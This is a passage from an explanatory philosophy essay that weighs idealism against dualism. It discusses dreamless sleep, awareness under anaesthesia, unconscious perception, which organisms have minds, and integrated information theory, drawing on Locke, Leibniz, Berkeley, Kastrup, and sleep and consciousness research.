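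Hoffman writes that his theory "explains what special relativity assumes". The Trace Institute's *Whitepaper*, on a more recent version of the theory, is more careful. It lists both of Einstein's theories of relativity, quantum wave functions and the elementary particles among eight conjectures that researchers still have to establish. QRI's *Reflections on Fusions of Consciousness*, a review of an earlier paper by the same group, recommended cautious language, which still seems like good advice. So far Hoffman and his colleagues have proved theorems about Markov chains and noticed some suggestive resemblances to physics, but they haven't derived any part of physics from experience.

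Even if this theory succeeded completely, it might not help the idealist much. Hoffman and his colleagues accept that someone could take it as a deeper theory of physics with no consciousness in it. They answer that it starts from consciousness and is not a theory of what consciousness is. But none of their theorems depends on the states being experiences. The states could be anything that changes with the right probabilities, so the theory describes only structure and behaviour. Idealists make the same objection to physics as an account of what the world is made of.

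### What dualists save and what they pay

Dualists don't have to explain how matter could come from consciousness, because they take matter as basic. They can accept the physicists' account of space, time and causes as it stands. On their view, matter would have existed even if there had never been any minds. This is a considerable advantage, since idealists have made little progress in showing how distance or an exact law of repulsion could consist of experience.

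Dualists must accept two kinds of basic fact, with laws connecting them, and explain what a non-physical mind can do in a world where physical causes seem to be enough. They also have no account of what matter is in itself. They can say that matter is only structure and behaviour, which leaves relations without things to be related, or that it has an inner nature we know nothing about. Chalmers remembers hearing as a graduate student that "one starts as a materialist, then one becomes a dualist, then a panpsychist", and finally an idealist. He thinks this puzzle about matter is what moves people beyond dualism. He has become a dualist himself and "flirted heavily" with panpsychism.

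Dualists' ignorance of the inner nature of matter is a weaker objection to their view than it may seem. Matter could have a nature that nobody will ever discover, and many physicalists don't know its nature either. Idealists can say what kind of thing an electron is, but not what it is like to be one or what the cosmic mind experiences where the electron is. Their answer is therefore only slightly more informative than the dualist's.

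Idealists also need the same physical laws as dualists, and as much structure as the dualist's matter has. They may be able to avoid the laws linking matter to experience, but only if they can solve the constitution problem.

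## Unconscious states and things without minds

Even if an idealist could show that a garden fork is made of experience, she would still have to explain why the fork seems to feel nothing, and why people seem to feel nothing for part of each night. Dualists face versions of both questions. If the soul's whole nature is to be conscious, it isn't clear what happens to it during dreamless sleep. And anyone who thinks that only some bodies have minds needs a rule that determines which ones do.

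### Whether the mind always thinks

When Pierre Gassendi asked whether the soul always thinks, Descartes replied that it must, since it is a thinking substance. "Thinking" for him includes feeling, so he held that even an infant in the womb has experiences, probably of pain, pleasure, heat and cold. We forget them, he argued, because a mind joined to a body can remember a thought only if the thought leaves a trace in the brain, and the brain of an infant or a deep sleeper is unsuited to forming one.

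Locke attacked Descartes's view that the soul always thinks in the second book of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He thought that thinking is to the soul as motion is to the body, an activity rather than its nature. He accused Descartes's followers of concluding that the soul thinks all night only because they had already assumed that thinking is its nature. He also ridiculed the idea of thoughts that the thinker isn't conscious of, comparing it to saying that a man is always hungry but doesn't always feel it. This is a good reply to anyone who believes in unconscious thoughts, but Descartes can say that the sleeper was conscious of her thoughts and then forgot them.

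Locke also argues against the claim that sleepers think but forget their thoughts. If the gardener's soul thinks all night and she is never aware of it, it is hard to see why those thoughts are hers. Locke imagines one soul that thinks in Castor's body while Pollux sleeps and in Pollux's while Castor sleeps, with neither man ever aware of the other's thoughts. He thinks they would be two persons, as distinct as Socrates and Plato. The example doesn't show that the soul stops thinking during sleep, only that it could think all night without this being of any concern to the person who has it.

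Descartes argued that the mind, unlike the body, has no parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism and Mind* adds another reply on his behalf, that a gap in consciousness divides the mind only in time, not in space. This protects his argument from indivisibility but leaves open what a purely thinking thing is during the gap.

Leibniz answered Locke in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which he finished around 1704 and never published. He held that we always have countless perceptions too faint to notice. Someone who hears the roar of the sea must in some way perceive each wave, though she would not notice one wave alone. A noise could not wake a sleeper unless she had some slight perception of its beginning, just as no force could break a rope unless a smaller force first stretched it a little.

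But the noise could affect her ear and brain from the start without affecting her experience until the activity in her brain grew strong enough. It is also unclear whether Leibniz's faint perceptions feel like anything. He distinguishes perceiving something, which for him means representing it, from being aware of it. If she feels nothing, her soul has states without experience, and we still face the hard problem of why its other states come with experience. If she feels something, Leibniz agrees with Descartes and has only given a better reason why she doesn't remember it.

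Berkeley had a neater solution. He thought that time, for any mind, is just the succession of its ideas, so no time passes for a mind that has none. The gardener's first thought in the morning directly follows her last thought at night, with no gap in which her soul could fail to think. But a neighbour who sat up beside her had eight hours of ideas in the meantime, and Berkeley has to say that it makes no sense to ask what the gardener's mind was doing at three o'clock, though the question seems reasonable.

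One can also give up the claim that the mind always thinks. Mill said that in believing his mind will exist through a dreamless sleep, he believes only that his capability of feeling will survive it. Swinburne compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. When the current is off, the bulb gives no light but still exists.

This view is closer to what most people believe, but it weakens the soul as an answer to the hard problem. A bulb that is switched off still has glass and a filament. If a sleeping soul likewise has some nature other than experience, we have to explain why a thing with that nature has experiences, which is the hard problem again. If it has no such nature, all that seems to remain during sleep is a capacity for experience that belongs to nothing. Property dualists avoid this trouble because they hold that the brain persists through sleep and the laws linking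 it to experience produce no experience during that time.

### What people say when someone wakes them

Locke proposed waking a man from a sound sleep and asking him what he was thinking at that moment. Researchers have done this since the 1930s, and an answer of "nothing" has at least three possible explanations. The sleeper may have had no experience, may have had one and forgotten it on waking, or may have had a bare awareness with no content, such as images or thoughts, to report.

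In a typical study, *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013) had seven people spend 44 nights in a laboratory. A computer woke them with a sound every 15 to 30 minutes, and they described their most recent experience. The researchers separately counted reports of "I was experiencing something but do not remember what", which sleep scientists call white dreams.

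*We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* (Stucky, 2025) reviewed 69 such studies published since 2000. The table gives the average share of awakenings that led to each answer. REM sleep is the stage with rapid eye movements and the most vivid dreams. N2 and N3 are successively deeper stages of non-REM sleep.

| Stage | Experience with content | White dream | No experience reported |
|---|---|---|---|
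| REM | 83% | 7% | 13% |
| N2 | 53% | 22% | 36% |
| N3 | 51% | 29% | 21% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because only 22 of the studies reported all three answers. People woken from the deepest sleep described an experience about half the time. An early study found dreams after only 7% of awakenings from non-REM sleep, but researchers at the time asked people what they had been dreaming. Later, researchers asked what had been going through people's minds, so the answers included stray thoughts as well.

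The figures vary a great deal between laboratories. *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia* reports that people said they had been unconscious after 58% of awakenings from N2 and 77% from N3. The variation may come partly from how researchers wake people and where people sleep. In Stucky's analysis, calling sleepers by name produced about 10 percentage points more reports with content than an alarm did, and sleeping at home produced about 14 points more than sleeping in a laboratory. The method of waking comes after the experience, so it can't affect whether there was one. Stucky concludes that many people who report nothing had an experience and forgot it.

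That argument is convincing but limited, because Descartes needs every empty report to come from forgetting or from an experience without content. Windt, Nielsen and Thompson (2016) make the best case for contentless experience in *Does Consciousness Disappear in Dreamless Sleep?* They suggest that some white dreams may be accurate reports of a state with little or no content. Some experienced meditators also describe "witnessing" their sleep without images, thoughts or a sense of self. Windt and colleagues don't claim that such experience lasts all night, and they leave open whether any sleep is wholly unconscious.

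Scientists have tried to go beyond people's reports by measuring the brain. In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, six people slept for 29 nights while researchers sent magnetic pulses into the cortex, then woke them and asked what they had experienced. Within the same stage of sleep, the pulse set off a shorter chain of activity when the sleeper later reported no experience. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, describe an index of the complexity of the brain's response to such a pulse. The index is high in people who are awake or dreaming, including those who dream vividly under the anaesthetic ketamine, and low in dreamless sleep.

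We would expect these results if experience really stops. But researchers classified cases as conscious or unconscious by what people said on waking, so the results would look the same if the briefer response indicated only that the brain couldn't store memories. The index is more useful for patients who can't speak. Brain-damaged patients who can barely follow a face with their eyes almost always score as high as healthy people who are awake, which is some reason to think these patients feel pain.

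### Patients who squeeze a hand

Anaesthetists can question a patient during the period that the patient will later forget. Surgical patients often receive a drug that paralyses their muscles. In the isolated forearm technique, which Michael Tunstall introduced in 1977, the anaesthetist first inflates a cuff around one arm so that the drug doesn't reach the hand, and can then ask the apparently unconscious patient to squeeze with that hand.

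In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues reported asking 260 anesthetized patients to squeeze a hand just after a breathing tube went in, which is painful. Twelve of them, or 4.6%, squeezed, and five of the twelve squeezed again to say that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later remembered anything. In a 2023 study of adults under 40, 37 of 338 responded.

Locke thought it improbable that someone could think and remember nothing of it a moment later. The twelve patients show that a person can understand a request, answer it and not remember doing so. This does not prove that they were conscious, because their brains might have processed the request without any experience, but the simplest explanation of a squeeze that means "yes, it hurts" is that the patient felt pain.

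It is harder to know what the 248 patients who didn't squeeze experienced. They may have felt nothing, or they may have been dreaming with no awareness of the operating theatre, which researchers call disconnected consciousness. The technique can detect only people who are aware of their surroundings and able to respond, so it can't distinguish a dreaming patient from one with no experience.

### Seeing without seeing

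People who are awake also seem to take in things that they don't experience. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed people a number and asked whether it was larger or smaller than five. Just before it, they flashed another number for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters that hid it. People could not reliably tell whether there had been a hidden number. They still answered about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers called for the same answer, so their brains had apparently worked out the hidden number's size.

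The philosopher Ian Phillips has led the opposition to this interpretation. He argues that people who say they saw nothing may just be cautious. Someone with a very faint and confusing experience might well answer no when asked if she saw a number. He makes the same point about blindsight, since some patients mention a vague impression that something moved. He also doubts that a hidden number's effect on the brain always amounts to perception by the person.

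In 2015, Megan Peters and Hakwan Lau tried to get around people's caution by removing the yes-or-no question. They showed people two masked displays, only one of which contained a tilted pattern. People guessed the direction of the tilt in both, then bet on which guess was more likely to be right. If unconscious perception were common, there should be some patterns so faint that people would guess the tilt better than chance but bet at random. Peters and Lau found no such patterns.

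This is good evidence that people have some access to whatever guides their guesses, but it doesn't show that they had an experience, because a person could bet well on a hunch. The dispute is hard to settle because each side has a measure that favours it. We will miss faint experiences if we rely on what people say, but judging by how well they perform would count as conscious anything that helps them do so.

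The outcome matters little to a dualist, who holds that some brain processes come with experience and others don't, and that psychophysical laws determine which. An idealist can't simply say that the hidden number affected a brain process with no experience in it, because under idealism brain processes are themselves experiences, or appearances of them.

### Experience that nobody can report

Kastrup gives the most direct answer, that nothing in a living person is unconscious. He holds that a body is how a dissociated mind looks from outside, so every process in it, even in the liver and the toes, could correspond to some experience. We don't report most of these experiences because we lack access to them. To report an experience, a person has to notice that she is having it, which is a separate mental act. The gardener probably felt her boots against her ankles all morning, though she noticed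 the feeling only when her neighbour admired them. Other experiences may be cut off from the part of her mind that reports experiences, as an alter's are.

In support, he cites studies that avoid asking for reports. For example, when researchers show a different picture to each eye, people see the pictures alternately, and their eye movements can reveal which one they are seeing. Such studies show that people have experiences without reporting them, but researchers know what the eye movements mean because people also say what they see. No one has ever reported what the liver feels, so researchers have no reports to match with signals from it.

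This makes Kastrup's claim very hard to test. On his view, a sleeper who describes a dream was conscious, and one who reports nothing was also conscious but lacked access to the experience. He can say the same of patients who don't squeeze when asked and people who insist they saw no number. Kastrup could reply, correctly, that nobody can prove the liver feels nothing either.

But the effects of brain damage seem to favor Kastrup's opponents. Damage to some parts of the brain removes particular experiences, while other parts seem to contribute none. The cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cortex, yet Tononi and Boly point out that even widespread damage to it doesn't affect consciousness directly. A dualist can say that the cerebellum produces no experience. Kastrup has to suppose that it is the outward appearance of either a rich mental life that the person is never aware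 of, or something too simple to matter.

Other cosmic idealists can say that the universe has experiences where the sleeping gardener's brain is, but that none of them are hers. She would then be completely unconscious in a world that consists entirely of consciousness. This fits the ordinary view of sleep, but it makes the constitution problem harder, because the idealist must explain why the experiences in her head make up a subject at noon but not at three in the morning.

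### Which bodies have minds

For Berkeley, a garden fork is a collection of ideas, and ideas perceive nothing. Only spirits perceive, and God decides which collections of ideas go with a spirit. Berkeley included even tiny animals, since Philonous, his spokesman in the *Three Dialogues*, assumes that a mite can see its own foot. Berkeley thought we infer other minds from the movements and speech we suppose they cause. But nothing in his system rules out a spirit that perceives the world from the fork's position, and a gardener would notice no difference if there were one. Observation can give us only hints about how God decides which things have minds.

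Substance dualists have to say which bodies get souls, when they get them, and where the souls come from. Descartes took the flexible use of language as the sign of a rational soul and concluded that animals have none. Many Christian dualists say that God creates each soul and joins it to a body, often at conception. But an embryo can split into identical twins during its first two weeks or so, and a soul without parts can't split with it. Either one twin keeps the original soul and the other receives a new one, though nothing in the embryos determines which, or the original embryo had two souls from the start.

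Hasker's view that a nervous system generates a soul once it is complex enough avoids this problem, because the split happens before there are any neurons. But nervous systems develop gradually, both in the womb and in evolution, while something without parts presumably either exists or doesn't. So at some point an animal with a soul had parents without one. This is strange, but property dualists are no better off if experience is also all or nothing, as Chalmers is inclined to think, since there would then have been a first conscious animal too. Hasker can add that the first souls had very dim experiences, so the step was small.

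For a property dualist, psychophysical laws determine which things have experience, and nobody has found those laws. If the argument about replacing neurons with chips is right, the laws concern a system's organisation and not its material, but we still wouldn't know which kinds of organisation count. Chalmers has been willing to consider that there is some experience wherever there is information, and that even a thermostat might have a very simple kind. A garden fork also carries information, for instance in its temperature, so on this version of the law everything may have some experience. The fork would have experience without needing to be a subject that thinks.

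Kastrup gives a more definite rule, that every living organism is a separate mind and nothing else is. His argument from the boundary of the body applies directly only to people, who know from the inside where their bodies end. He extends the rule to all organisms because they behave somewhat as we do; some amoebae, for example, build vase-shaped shells from grains of sand. He also argues that metabolism, the chemistry by which living things maintain themselves, sets them apart as a single natural kind.

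But the gardener's cells metabolise too. A white blood cell crawls through her tissues and swallows bacteria much as an amoeba would. If the amoeba has a mind because of its metabolism and behaviour, so should the cell, and she would contain trillions of minds. Kastrup could say that a cell inside an organism belongs to the larger mind. Then having its own mind would depend on whether a cell is part of something bigger rather than on its metabolism, and a cell would gain a mind when a biologist moved it to a dish. Laboratories have kept cells from Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient, alive in dishes since 1951.

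Frozen embryos are also a problem for the rule. Clinics store human embryos for years at −196 °C, when their metabolism has effectively stopped, and some later grow into healthy children. On Kastrup's view, the embryo's mind presumably dissolves into the cosmic one, and when the embryo thaws, either the same mind returns or a new one replaces it. He can accept this, but it is hard to see what could determine which of the two happened.

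### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed a rule meant to determine exactly whether any physical system is conscious. His integrated information theory starts from experience, as idealists do. The 2025 overview by Tononi and Boly lists five features that they think every conceivable experience has: it exists for itself, is specific, is unified, has a definite border and has a structure. They translate each feature into a requirement on causes and effects. For example, because experience exists for itself, whatever underlies it must have effects on itself.

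Integrated information, written φ, measures a system's unity. It is roughly how much of its power to affect itself a system would lose if it were cut at its weakest point. If two lamps each copy the other's last state, cutting the connection between them changes what the pair can do, so the pair has some integrated information. If each lamp copies only its own last state, a cut between them changes nothing, so the pair has none, and under the theory the two lamps are not a single system.

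On this theory, experience has a definite border, so where systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. In a human being this is probably a region towards the back of the cortex, whose neurons have dense, grid-like connections. The cerebellum is excluded because it consists of largely independent modules. This restriction explains why the gardener has one mind and not a separate one in each cell, which Kastrup's rule doesn't clearly settle. It also implies that if someone gradually weakened the fibres that join the halves of her brain, one consciousness would suddenly become two.

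Tononi and Boly conclude that only conscious systems exist in their own right, and that everything else exists for something else. On their view, the gardener's neurons don't exist as separate things while she is conscious. A table or a planet is an "extrinsic entity", a tight cluster of tiny systems that they call "ontological dust". In dreamless sleep, the gardener's neurons fall silent for a moment after almost any stimulus, so different causes no longer have different effects, and integrated information collapses. She has then ceased to exist, although her body weighs the same and her friend can still see it.

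This theory answers Locke without requiring a soul that thinks all night or one that persists unconscious. It leaves open what makes the sleeper the same person in the morning, because the conscious thing that existed at midnight did not last. The theory would have to appeal to her brain and memories, as a physicalist would.

The view resembles idealism, but Tononi and Boly also say that there is a real world beyond anyone's experience, which we know by its causes and effects. Whether they are idealists depends on whether specks of dust have experience. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, anything with a maximum of integrated information above zero is conscious. If so, each speck has a little experience, the world consists of minds, and the theory is close to micro-idealism. Tononi and Boly say only that such specks would not be conscious "in any meaningful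 way". If the specks have no experience at all, the world contains something besides consciousness, and the claim that only conscious things genuinely exist looks more like a decision about how to use the word "exist" than a discovery.

The theory also faces the argument from structure and function. On this theory, an experience is just a structure of causes and effects, and one can ask why that structure should feel like anything, as one can about any brain process. Tononi and Boly would reply that they begin with experience and look for the structure that matches it, so they never have to derive feeling from causes. That is a reasonable way to search for a match, but it doesn't explain why the match holds. It seems to leave the theory with a brute identity, like the one some physicalists accept between pain and a brain state.

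The theory makes predictions that go against common sense. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, showed that it implies a large enough grid of very simple components could be highly conscious, and he took this to refute the theory. Tononi and Boly accept the implication, but answer that intuition is a poor guide here and that the cortex itself has a grid-like structure, which could explain why space feels extended. They also think that ordinary computers would have almost no consciousness even if they did everything we do, because the hardware breaks up into small modules whatever program it runs. Kastrup denies that robots are conscious too, arguing that people made them to imitate living things.

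Adrien Doerig and colleagues raise a more damaging objection, the unfolding argument. For any network with feedback that has integrated information, one can construct a network without feedback that responds to inputs in the same way but has no integrated information. The two would give the same reports in every experiment, so no experiment could show that one is conscious and the other isn't. Tononi and Boly say this assumes that consciousness depends on what a system does. But the objection needs only the weaker assumption that scientists learn about other minds through what people do and say. The theory's supporters can test it on human brains, where few people doubt that reports usually accompany experience, and then extend it to other systems as the best explanation available. How far one trusts the extension depends on how well the theory performs in the human tests.

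Tests of integrated information theory have had mixed results so far. In 2025 the Cogitate consortium published experiments on 256 people, testing predictions that supporters of the theory and of a rival one had agreed on in advance. The back of the cortex carried information about a picture for as long as people saw it, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony within that region that it also predicted. Work on the theory continues, for example in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure: Towards a Chemistry of Experience* (2026). Criticism also continues, for example in the review *Integrated information theory* by Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026). Some critics want to keep integrated information as a measure of brain activity that goes with consciousness but drop the claim that it is consciousness.

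Nobody can yet apply the theory's exact rule to a brain, because it requires counting every group of units that has a joint cause and effect, and then every way those causes and effects can overlap. Two units allow at most 3 groups and 7 overlaps, and four units allow at most 15 groups and 32,767 overlaps. For a thousand units, the number is far too large to write out. Researchers therefore rely on rough substitutes, such as the brain's response to a magnetic pulse.

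A bee has about 800,000 neurons. Tononi and Boly suggest that a complete map of their connections could show whether they form one large integrated system, as the human cortex seems to, or many separate ones, like the cerebellum. If they form one, and its estimated level of integration is not far below that of a dreaming person, it would be reasonable to think that a bee feels something. A property dualist could reason the same way from the same map, treating integrated information as the quantity in a psychophysical law.
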